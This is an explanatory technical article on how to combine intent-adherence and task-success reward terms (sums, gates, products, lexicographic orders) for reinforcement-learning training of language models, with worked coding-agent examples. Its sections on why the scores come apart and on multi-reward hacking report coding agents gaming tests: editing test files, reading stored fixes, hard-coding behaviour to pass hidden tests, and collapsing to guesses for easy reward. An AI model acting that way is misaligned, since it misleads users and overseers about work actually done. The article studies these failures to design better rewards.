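# Gated, multiplicative and lexicographic composition of reward terms for language-model training

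## Reward terms and how they train a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable.

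Users usually care about more than one thing in a response. For example, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code on its own) may fix a bug but ignore a limit the user set on how to fix it. Developers can score the fix and whether the agent obeyed the limit separately, but the training algorithm takes a single number, so they need a formula to combine the two scores. They can add the scores with weights, use one score to gate the other, multiply them, or rank responses on one score and use the other only to break ties. The choice matters most for responses that do well on one score and badly on the other.

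### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many later training recipes use or adapt. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 of them in the original experiments).
2. A grader gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage $A_i$.
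4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, making responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The version of $\sigma$ here, which divides by the group size, follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as its estimate and saves the cost.

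If only the first response in a group of four passes the tests for a programming task, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so $\mu = 0.25$. The squared distances from the average are 0.5625 for the first response and 0.0625 for each of the others, which gives $\sigma = \sqrt{0.75/4} \approx 0.433$. The first response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, which encourages responses that scored above the group's average and discourages those that scored below it (*COPO*, 2025).

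Suppose instead that three of the four pass. Each passing response still has a reward of 1, but its advantage is only 0.58, and the failing response has an advantage of $-1.73$. The effect of a response's reward on training therefore depends on the other responses in its group. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

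Some recipes don't divide by $\sigma$. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains an agent to write tests, only subtracts the group's average, so its advantages in the first example would be 0.75 and $-0.25$. With a single pass-or-fail reward, omitting the division mostly changes the scale between groups, but dividing can distort a reward that combines several terms. ExecCritic also keeps the older algorithm's limit on how far one round can move the model. Under its settings, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times.

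Coding agents are trained with the same loop, but their responses are far longer. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework in which a response is a whole working session, with dozens of commands and edits, and the reward is a single 1 or 0 from running the tests at the end. In one run, the average response grew from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900 during training.

GRPO with a single final reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a coding session is rewarded for passing tests, and the model fixes the bug but also rewrites a file the user wanted left alone, both actions get the same advantage. Over many groups, a habit that doesn't affect the test results becomes more likely about as often as it becomes less likely, while a habit that helps sessions pass becomes more likely on balance, whether or not the user would have allowed it.

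### Task success and intent adherence

The task-success term, $T$, is the grader's score for completing the task. In programming, the grader is usually a set of tests, and $T$ is either pass-or-fail or the share of tests passed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one way to produce such tests at scale. The method takes a change that programmers made to a real project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. In *CodeMidas* (2026), an agent writes the tests, running a reference copy of the program to get the correct outputs. An agent then reviews every check and removes demands that the task statement does not support, such as the exact wording of an error message.

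The intent-adherence term, $I$, scores how well the model keeps to what the user asked for, including stated limits, format and unstated purpose. Unstated purpose is the hardest of these to score. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions, which the developer spells out, from intentions, which are what the developer wants. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back, and found 16,118 well-supported episodes. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes and misread the request in 26.95%, for instance by building an endless scroll when the developer had meant numbered pages. (An episode can fall into both categories.) A program can often check whether the agent broke an explicit constraint, but a person or a model has to judge whether it misread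 the request.

Developers therefore get $I$ from two kinds of checker. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses short scripts to check limits on length, format and keywords, and a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and gives a verdict, to check matters like style and content. The paper's pilot experiment supports this split. The task was to pick the response that better followed an instruction. On limits that scripts can check, scripts were right 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. On style and content, scripts were right 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. Even the higher score in each category is too low to rely on heavily.

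Graders for coding agents divide the work in a similar way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) parses the code to check whether a function's signature (its name and inputs) has changed, and uses a judge model to assess whether the agent tampered needlessly with the computer it was working on. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write a new list of criteria for each bug report, which can include a limit on the edit, such as a property of the code that the edit must preserve.

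The division between $T$ and $I$ depends partly on what the tests check. If they check a limit the user set, $T$ measures whether the model obeyed it. Anything else the user wanted must be scored in $I$, or it isn't scored at all.

### Why the two scores come apart

$T$ alone is not enough, because responses that pass the tests don't always respect the user's wishes. One reason is that tests check the end state, and there can be easier ways to reach a passing end state than doing the work. Before adding defenses, Du and colleagues found that agents edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and read the project's stored history, which may contain the real fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is known as reward hacking. In response, the team hid the history while the agent works and withheld the tests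 until grading.

Those rates measure how often a behavior occurs, but training reinforces only behavior that increases reward. The Qwen Team also recorded how often each kind of session passed. In an environment they had already hardened, sessions that tampered with the tests passed less often than sessions overall (47.3% against 60.0%). Sessions in which the agent fetched a ready-made solution were rare, at 4.3%, but 72.3% of them passed. The correlations are weak and the tasks may differ, but fetching a solution is the kind of behavior GRPO would reinforce.

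When the same team trained without a monitor for shortcuts, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes, those with no flagged shortcut, fell sharply late in the run. Averaged over three benchmarks, the unmonitored model passed cleanly on 40.2% of tasks and with a flagged shortcut on another 28.6%. Grading on $T$ alone would have given a pass rate of 68.8%.

A coding agent can score well on tests without cheating and still not build what was asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, meaning a package of code that other programs can call. The agents were scored on 222 hidden tests, which ran against a small demonstration program meant to use the library. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. They scored between 148 and 189 and delivered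 real, if incomplete, libraries. In twelve runs the agents could run the tests as they worked, though not read them, and eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the twelve, the agent built behavior directly into the demonstration program and left at least one of the library's four main parts missing or unused, including one run that scored 221 with no library at all.

The paper checked this by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one such delivery, the score on the affected part stayed at 29 out of 29. In a delivery whose demonstration did use its library, the same step made 12 of the 29 tests fail. These results come from eighteen runs on one task, with no training, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do show that $T$ can be near-perfect while $I$ is poor, even when the tests are sound and nothing has leaked.

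Agents also break rules when breaking them earns nothing. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested 12 models on realistic coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each, of the kind companies and project maintainers write. The models obeyed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came up. Overall, 8,440 of 37,616 verdicts (about 22%) were failures. The models broke rules that forbid something or set a cap, the kind closest to a user's "don't touch this", 20.8% of the time. Every model also did worse on rules that went against its unprompted habits, by 5.8 percentage points on average, so some of the apparent obedience is only what the model would have done anyway.

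These rates support little more than a rough estimate of around one rule in five, on demanding jobs. A judge model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and an earlier version of the judging agreed with human reviewers only 69% of the time. The researchers also chose the jobs partly for how well they separated strong models from weak ones.

There is some evidence that breaking constraints and writing faulty code are separate failings in ordinary use as well. Tang and colleagues found that the two occurred together within a session at 0.71 times the rate expected by chance. Over the period they studied, broken constraints grew as a share of all episodes while faulty code shrank, although the overall rate of trouble fell. They suggest that current rewards may favor correct code because obedience to constraints is harder to measure. This explanation is a guess, since their logs contain no information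 about how the agents were trained, but the pattern is what one would expect from training on $T$ alone.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass without changing the public interface. The public interface is the part of the software that other programs rely on, namely the names of its functions, the inputs they take and the kind of result they return. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists renamed functions, altered parameters and removed members among the changes that can break dependent code, which may belong to people the user has never met.

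Say the function adds up a list of prices and takes an optional discount. The test hands it an empty list, expects zero and gets an error. The model writes four responses:

| Response | What the agent did | Failing test | Public interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handled the empty list inside the function | Now passes | Unchanged |
| B | Rewrote the function and dropped the discount option | Now passes | Changed |
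| C | Left the inputs alone, but the repair does not work | Still fails | Unchanged |
| D | Dropped the discount option, and the repair does not work | Still fails | Changed |

B passes because the test never uses the discount. Any other program that does use it will stop working.

Agents don't do this often. Ferdous and colleagues found potentially breaking changes in 2.69% of the file changes agents made when fixing bugs, against 5.32% for human programmers. In the function-writing tasks of Do and colleagues, none of the ten pairings of agent and model changed the required signature in more than 3.4% of cases, though one altered the documentation text it had been given in 59.3%. The interface rule is a useful example because a program can check it. Running the test separates A and B from C and D, and comparing the interface before and after separates A and C from B and D. A is clearly the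 best of the four, but people can disagree about whether B, which finishes the task, is better than C, which respects the user's limit.

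## How each formula ranks the same responses

Below, $I$ and $T$ are scores from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The running example uses only the extremes: response A has $I=1$ and $T=1$, B has $I=0$ and $T=1$, C has $I=1$ and $T=0$, and D has 0 on both. The developer should decide whether B ranks above C, but the choice of formula can settle this without the developer noticing.

### Four ways to combine the scores

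A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R = w_I I + w_T T, \qquad w_I, w_T > 0$$

The ratio of the weights determines how much one term must rise to offset a loss in the other. With $w_I = 2$ and $w_T = 1$, a response that loses 0.1 of $I$ keeps the same reward if it gains 0.2 of $T$, whether $I$ starts at 0.9 or at 0.1.

Each term in a sum also adds to the total regardless of the others. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, notes that this happens with every component of a linear reward, whether or not the answer is correct. The problem grows with the number of terms because many slightly positive scores can hide one that is critically low, as *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) warns. If a developer adds eight style checks to $I$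 and $T$ and weights all ten equally, breaking the public interface lowers B's reward by only a tenth of the maximum.

A hard gate makes one term count only if another, the gating term, reaches a threshold. With intent as the gating term and a threshold $\tau$,

$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } I \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gated formula can also add the gating term itself to the reward. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) chains such gates for coding agents. Rewards for individual steps count only if the session ends with a non-empty patch (a proposed change to the code). At each step, the rewards for choosing and calling tools count only if the software can parse the agent's command.

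A product multiplies the scores:

$$R = I \cdot T$$

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) discourage long answers by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group's average. A small increase in one factor raises a product by that increase times the other factor, so in $I \cdot T$ a gain in completion adds little to the product while intent adherence is near zero.

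A lexicographic order compares responses on one term and consults the other only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. With intent first, response $x$ ranks above response $y$ if

$$I_x > I_y, \quad \text{or} \quad I_x = I_y \text{ and } T_x > T_y$$

The definition in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) covers any number of terms: subtract one list of scores from the other, and the sign of the first nonzero difference decides. This gives an order and not a number, so a developer has to convert it into rewards for GRPO, for instance by using each response's rank in its group. (Ranking whole policies by their average scores is a different rule, and it can give different results.)

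### The four responses under each formula

The table uses a gate threshold of 1, though any threshold above zero gives the same result on binary scores. The table shows ranks for the lexicographic orders.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, $I + T$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, then B and C tied, then D |
| Sum favoring intent, $2I + T$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A, C, B, D |
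| Hard gate: $T$ if $I \ge \tau$, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, then B, C and D tied |
| Product, $I \cdot T$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, then B, C and D tied |
| Intent pays alone, $I(1+T)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, C, then B and D tied |
| Completion pays alone, $T(1+I)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| Lexicographic, intent first | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | A, C, B, D |
| Lexicographic, completion first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | A, B, C, D |

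The formulas all put A on top but differ on B and C.

The product is zero whenever either intent or completion is zero, so both terms are necessary and neither takes priority. B passes the test but scores zero because it fails on intent, and C leaves the interface alone but scores zero because it fails on completion. If the model writes these four responses as one group, GRPO discourages B and C exactly as strongly as D, which fails on both.

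The plain gate gives the same four numbers, even though its definition treats the terms differently. So with binary scores, gating on intent does not by itself put intent first. C beats B only if the formula gives C some reward for keeping to the limit.

### Which way the gate points

Multiplying out the two asymmetric formulas in the table shows where the priority comes from:

$$I(1+T) = I + I \cdot T, \qquad T(1+I) = T + I \cdot T$$

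$I(1+T)$ and $T(1+I)$ both add the same bonus, $I \cdot T$, for combining intent adherence with completion. They differ only in which term also earns reward on its own. In $I(1+T)$, intent adherence earns reward on its own and completion only adds to it, so C beats B. In $T(1+I)$, completion earns reward on its own and intent adherence only adds to it, so B beats C. Describing a reward only as "gated" omits this difference, which determines whether B or C ranks higher.

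$I(1+T)$ is still coarser than the intent-first lexicographic order, because it ties B with D, while the lexicographic order ranks B higher. If a group contains only those two kinds of response and rewards follow the lexicographic ranks, GRPO makes B more probable, even though B changes the interface. Under $I(1+T)$, every reward in that group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

Published gates point in both directions. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, put correctness first. They train models to answer questions about images, many of them mathematical, and the reward is

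$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,T + 0.75\,T P\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $F$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout. $P$ is the share of reasoning steps whose results match a reference solution, and $K$ is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the reported answer. (The letters differ from the paper's.) A wrong answer makes $T$ zero, which removes all credit for $P$ and $K$, so that partial agreement with the reference cannot make up for the error.

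The layout term, $F$, is the closest thing in this formula to intent adherence. It is outside the gate, so a wrong answer in the right layout still earns 0.10. Any correct answer scores higher, from 0.25 to about 1.21, but correctness outranks layout only because of the weights. If $F$ had a weight of 0.30, a wrong answer in the right layout would beat a correct answer that earned no other credit.

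A developer can also put completion first by accident, while trying to make a product of reward terms more lenient. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning, multiplies a score for useful steps by a factor for each of four kinds of low-value step. Each factor is $1 - \lambda r$, where $r$ is the share of steps of that kind. The paper keeps $\lambda$ below 1 so that no factor can reach zero, because in a pure product a single kind of step could wipe out the whole reward.

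Suppose a developer borrows this device for intent and writes

$$R = T\,\bigl(1 - \lambda(1 - I)\bigr)$$

B now earns $1 - \lambda$, while C still earns nothing. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the formula is exactly half of $T(1+I)$. The original formula prioritized neither term, but softening only the intent factor makes it put completion first.

A lexicographic order can put either task success or another goal first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts task success first so that feedback on lower-priority goals doesn't override it. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a teacher model. This method uses the priority order to choose which teacher's predictions to follow, without combining the goals into one reward number.

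### When a product is a gate

If both scores are binary, $I \cdot T$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. The plain gate gives the same result.

Multiplying and gating give the same rewards whenever the gating term is binary, even if the other term is graded. Li, Lou and colleagues show this for answer length by comparing their product of correctness and a length factor with a common alternative that applies a length penalty only to correct answers. Both rewards are zero for a wrong answer. For a correct one, the length factor can be any number between 0 and 1, and a suitably scaled penalty gives exactly the same value. The same reasoning covers a coding task in which a program marks the interface $I$ as pass or fail and $T$ is the share of tests passed. Multiplying by $I$ and gating on it then produce identical rewards, so the choice between them matters only if $I$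 is graded.

A product of graded scores can still act as a kind of AND if the scores are probabilities. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define a response as good on a property if raters would prefer it to a reference response. They train on the sum of the log probabilities that the response is good on each property. This sum is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities, so it ranks responses in the same order as the product but changes the gaps between them. The product equals the probability that the response is good on every property if the judgments on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response.

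One worked example compares a balanced response, with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, with a lopsided one at 45% and 99%. The usual method adds the raw rewards, which are the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the two responses tie. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the balanced response ranks higher.

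This ranking holds even if the two properties aren't independent. The balanced response, with a 90% chance of being good on each property, has at least an 80% chance of being good on both, while the lopsided response has at most a 45% chance. The example also doesn't count against every kind of sum. Adding log-odds lets 99% on one property offset 45% on the other because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Adding the probabilities themselves still ranks the balanced response higher, 1.80 to 1.44.

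### When a sum is a priority order

On binary scores, a weighted sum reproduces the intent-first lexicographic order whenever $w_I > w_T > 0$. In descending order, the rewards are then $w_I + w_T$ for A, $w_I$ for C, $w_T$ for B and 0 for D. For example, a weight of 1.01 on intent and 1 on completion is enough to produce this order.

With more than two binary terms, the weights have to grow quickly. Argelich, Lynce and Marques-Silva (2009) show in *On Solving Boolean Multilevel Optimization Problems* that each weight must exceed the total of all lower-priority weights. Their example is a program that decides which software packages to install. Each rule about which packages need or exclude one another has a weight of 16. Installing the package the user asked for has a weight of 8, keeping one already installed has 4, and leaving out each of three others has 1. The weights below 4, 8 and 16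 add up to 3, 7 and 15, so no combination of lower-priority gains can outweigh a higher priority.

If every level has one term and the weights are whole numbers, the smallest weights that enforce strict priority are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each of Huang and colleagues' coding jobs has at least 25 rules. Ranking 25 rules in strict priority would require a top weight of $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million.

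Graded scores need a stronger condition even with two terms. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between two different levels of $I$. Take two responses, $x$ and $y$, where $x$ is higher on intent. Its lead from intent is at least $w_I \delta$. The most that $y$ can gain back from completion is $w_T$ times the full range of $T$. The sum therefore puts $x$ first in every case only if

$$w_I\,\delta > w_T\,(T_{\max} - T_{\min})$$

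Suppose $T$ runs from 0 to 1. If a checker scores intent in steps of 0.1, $w_I$ must be more than 10 times $w_T$, and if it uses steps of 0.01, more than 100 times. If $I$ can take any value in a range, the gaps between scores can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is enough.

Operations researchers use the same rule. In *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem*, Bangerter, Schindl and colleagues (2026) plan technicians' working days for the French utility EDF. The plan must first maximize the total duration of the jobs done and then minimize cost. To combine both goals in one sum, they calculate a weight for duration by taking an upper bound on how much the cost can rise, dividing it by the smallest possible change in total duration, and adding 1. This weight is often so large that it can cause rounding errors in the solver, so they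 also optimize in two passes, finding the maximum duration and then the cheapest plan that achieves it.

The condition is a quick test of any claim that a weighted reward sets a strict priority. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, train a model to write recipes in JSON, a text format that programs can read. They say their weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for validity and 0.5 for correctness, approximates a lexicographic preference for valid JSON over correct content. Validity is pass-or-fail and correctness runs from 0 to 1, so the condition holds for this pair because correctness can add at most 0.5, which is less than the 1.0 for validity.

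Validity comes before correctness in this reward, but not before everything else, because the reward has three more terms. Including the required fields is worth up to 1.0, standard formatting up to 0.4 and an acceptable length 0.01. Together with correctness, these terms can change the reward by about 1.9, nearly twice the weight of validity. For example, an output with every required field in a properly labeled code block earns 1.4 even if a missing bracket makes it invalid and its content is all wrong. A valid output with none of those fields, no code block and equally wrong content earns 1.0.

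### Two responses with graded scores

Suppose now that a judge model grades intent adherence, $I$, and that $T$ is the share of tests passed. Response X follows the request closely but passes few tests, with $I = 0.9$ and $T = 0.2$. Response Y passes most tests but follows the request less closely, with $I = 0.6$ and $T = 0.9$.

| Formula | X | Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I + T$ | 1.10 | 1.50 | Y |
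| $3I + T$ | 2.90 | 2.70 | X |
| $I \cdot T$ | 0.18 | 0.54 | Y |
| $I(1+T)$ | 1.08 | 1.14 | Y |
| $T$ if $I \ge 0.8$, else 0 | 0.20 | 0 | X |
| Lexicographic, intent first | 1st | 2nd | X |

The gate and the product were identical on binary scores, but here they pick different responses. $I(1+T)$ ranked A, B, C and D by intent first, but it ranks Y above X even though X has the higher intent score. The factor $1+T$ only runs from 1 to 2, so completion can make up for at most a halving of $I$. The formula therefore guarantees the intent-first order only when one intent score is more than double the other, and X's 0.9 is less than double Y's 0.6.

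The weighted-sum ranking of these two responses reverses when $0.3\,w_I$ exceeds $0.7\,w_T$, that is, when intent has more than about 2.3 times the weight of completion. That ratio is not enough to reverse the ranking of every pair.

The gate and the lexicographic order both rank X above Y, the gate because Y's intent score is below the 0.8 threshold and the lexicographic order because X's intent score is higher. If the threshold were 0.6, the gate would give Y 0.9 and X 0.2. Differences in intent above the threshold don't affect the gate's score, so with the threshold at 0.8, a response with $I = 0.8$ and $T = 0.3$ would rank above X. A response with $I = 0.79$ would score zero however many tests it passed. The lexicographic order has no such jump at a fixed score, but any difference in intent decides the ranking, so a response with $I = 0.91$ that passes no tests would rank above one with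 $I = 0.90$ that passes them all.

The product is zero if either term is zero. When both terms are above zero, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Halving $I$ and doubling $T$, for example, leaves the reward unchanged, whatever the starting scores. Going from X to Y divides intent by 1.5 and multiplies completion by 4.5, so the reward triples and the product ranks Y highest.

Here the product is more permissive than the equal-weight sum. For a response with $I = 0.6$ to match X, the sum requires $T = 0.5$, while the product requires only 0.3. At $T = 0.4$, the product would rank that response above X and the sum would rank it below. This happens because the product rewards proportional gains, and when completion starts low, a small absolute gain is a large proportional one. A developer can change the trade-off by raising $I$ to a power, but X ranks above Y only when that power exceeds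 about 3.7. Even then, the formula still lets completion make up for lower intent, though it requires a larger gain in completion to do so.

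## The case for adding weighted terms

Liu, Dong and colleagues observe in *GDPO* (2026) that developers who train on several rewards usually add them and run GRPO on the total, often without checking that the method suits the job. Some of this is habit, but sums also have advantages that the other formulas lack.

### What a sum offers

A model can learn from each term of a sum even when it fails on the others. Suppose all four attempts at the price-list bug fail the test, and only one leaves the public interface alone. The product and the plain gate give every attempt a reward of zero, so this is a silent group, with no differences in reward to learn from. The sum $I + T$ gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO reinforces the attempt that left the interface alone. The sum also gives a signal in the opposite case, where every attempt changes the interface and only one passes the test. $I(1+T)$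 gives a signal only in the first case, and $T(1+I)$ only in the second.

Experiments that reward only format show how much a model can gain from a secondary term. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for formatting its mathematical solutions correctly improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers for about the first 15 training steps. The paper attributes roughly 85% of the improvement in those steps to format. The format-only model barely improved after that, even after 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded a small model whenever the grader could find a final answer in its response, right or wrong. The model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by about 29%, less than it did when correct answers were rewarded.

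Some of this gain probably comes from the grading. A grader that can't find an answer marks it wrong, so a model that learns to format its answers properly scores higher without getting better at mathematics. Learning the format is still useful early in training, when a correct answer in the wrong place would otherwise earn no reward.

Weights are also easy to read. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) trains a model to recognize emotions with six reward terms, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy has a weight of 4.0, two terms for the use of evidence have 2.0 each, citing hypotheses has 1.0, and format and the structure of the reasoning have 0.5 each. A reader can see from these weights that breaking the format lowers the reward as much as losing 0.125 of accuracy, and that accuracy has no strict priority, since the other five weights add up to 6.0. The team chose the weights by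 trying a coarse grid on a validation set, and a developer who dislikes the result can change one number and train again.

The weights can also change during training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gradually raises the weight of a reward based on a knowledge graph (a network of facts related to the question).

Finally, developers sometimes want a trade-off. If a user asks for a short fix, "preferably under 50 lines", a working fix of 52 lines falls only slightly short. A hard gate at 50 lines would give it the same reward as a fix that does nothing, and an intent-first lexicographic order would rank a broken fix of 49 lines above it. A sum can subtract a little for the extra lines and keep the rest of the reward. The case is weaker when the user states a real limit, such as "without changing the public interface", because the user hasn't offered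 to trade that limit for anything.

### DeepSeek-R1 and later recipes

The best-known additive reward comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model with no fine-tuning on worked examples. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

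with equal weights. Rules checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, and test cases checked code. The format term rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of designated tags. Over training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

So an equal-weight sum can work very well, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why it did here. The tags don't interfere with solving the problem. Once the model has learned the format and every response in a group uses the tags, the format term no longer affects the advantages, because rewards of 2 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

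DeepSeek also summed reward terms for the full model, DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero had tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output more readable. Sums handle this kind of deliberate trade-off well. A later stage also added scores from reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer. DeepSeek used these scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

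Later recipes treated format differently. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a model on questions about what characters in a story believe. They cut the format reward to 0.1, against 1 for a correct answer, and gave credit for correctness only if the format was right. A response could earn 1.1, 0.1 or 0.

Other papers leave out the format reward. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped inspecting frames. An immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward, while each attempt to use a tool risked a format error and a reward of zero. *FrameThinker* removed the format reward and relied on the software that runs the tools, which ends the session after an invalid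 command. *InftyThink+* (2026), whose model reasons in rounds and summarizes each round for the next, also omits the format reward, because if the software can't parse a round, the process stops and the model normally loses the task reward.

In both recipes, the software acts as a gate. This works for format because nothing can continue without it, but most of what users ask for isn't required in that way. Response B in the running example, for instance, breaks the public interface and still passes the test.

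### Why a model collects the easy term first

The main objection to sums is that a model raises whichever term is easiest to raise, sometimes at the expense of the one the developer cares about most. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, work out how this happens for a common reward with three levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \beta & \text{if it is wrong but well formatted} \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

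with $\alpha > \beta > \gamma$. They assume that a correct answer is always well formatted, since the grader couldn't read it otherwise. Let $T$ be 1 for a correct answer and $F$ be 1 for a well-formatted one. The reward is then a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$R = \gamma + (\alpha - \beta)\,T + (\beta - \gamma)\,F$$

Sarangi and Salam's reward levels of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, for example, are a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.1 on format.

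Let $p_T$ be the model's current chance of answering correctly and $p_F$ its chance of producing a well-formatted answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the update to the model's reasoning has two parts, each scaled by how often the model already succeeds. One part moves the model toward the reasoning it uses when it answers correctly, with strength $(\alpha-\beta)\,p_T$. The other moves it toward the reasoning it uses when the answer is merely well formatted, with strength $(\beta-\gamma)\,p_F$.

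With Sarangi and Salam's weights, the format term has a strength of 0.09 for a model that gets the format right 90% of the time. The correctness term has a strength of 0.5 on a question the model answers correctly half the time, but 0.01 on one it answers correctly 1% of the time. On the second question, the format term is nine times as strong as the correctness term, even though its weight is a tenth as large.

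A strong format reward does no harm if every kind of reasoning leads to a well-formatted answer equally often, because it then favors none of them. It can do harm when a shortcut produces well-formatted answers more often than careful work does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns 0.1. A careful attempt at a hard question is correct 2% of the time and well formatted 80% of the time, perhaps because long answers sometimes run out of space. A quick guess is correct 1% of the time and always well formatted. The careful attempt earns $0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10$ on average and the guess earns $0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11$, so training favors guessing. If the careful attempt were correct half the time, it would earn 0.58 and training would favor it. The same problem occurred in FrameThinker, whose model stopped using its tools.

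Zhou and colleagues point out that making $\beta$ negative, so that a wrong answer always loses points, doesn't help by itself, because only the differences $\alpha-\beta$ and $\beta-\gamma$ affect the update. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each of Sarangi and Salam's levels gives 0.6, $-0.4$ and $-0.5$, which makes the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer negative but doesn't change what the model learns.

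Their own correction divides each term by the model's current success rate on it:

$$R' = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{p_T}\,T + \frac{\beta-\gamma}{p_F}\,F$$

The two strengths then equal the weights the developer chose, however hard the question is. But the success rates must be estimated from the sampled responses, and these estimates are poor when correct answers are rare. If a group has no correct answers, the model still learns only about format from it.

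In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show how badly adding weighted rewards can work. They trained two small models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions existed, so the two goals were compatible. With equal weights, both models learned to write about nine tokens, just enough to put a guess in the required box. The larger model solved 22.0% of held-out problems in at least one of four tries, against 63.4% for the same model trained on correctness alone. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, it solved 21.3%.

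The same pattern appeared in programming. When the team added an equal reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, the larger model learned to write fast programs that were wrong. Its success rate in four tries was 35.0%, compared with 59.3% when it was trained on correctness alone.

In another experiment, the second reward went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were safe for the larger model but not for the smaller one, which ended up giving negative answers almost every time. Smaller weights on the second reward only delayed this.

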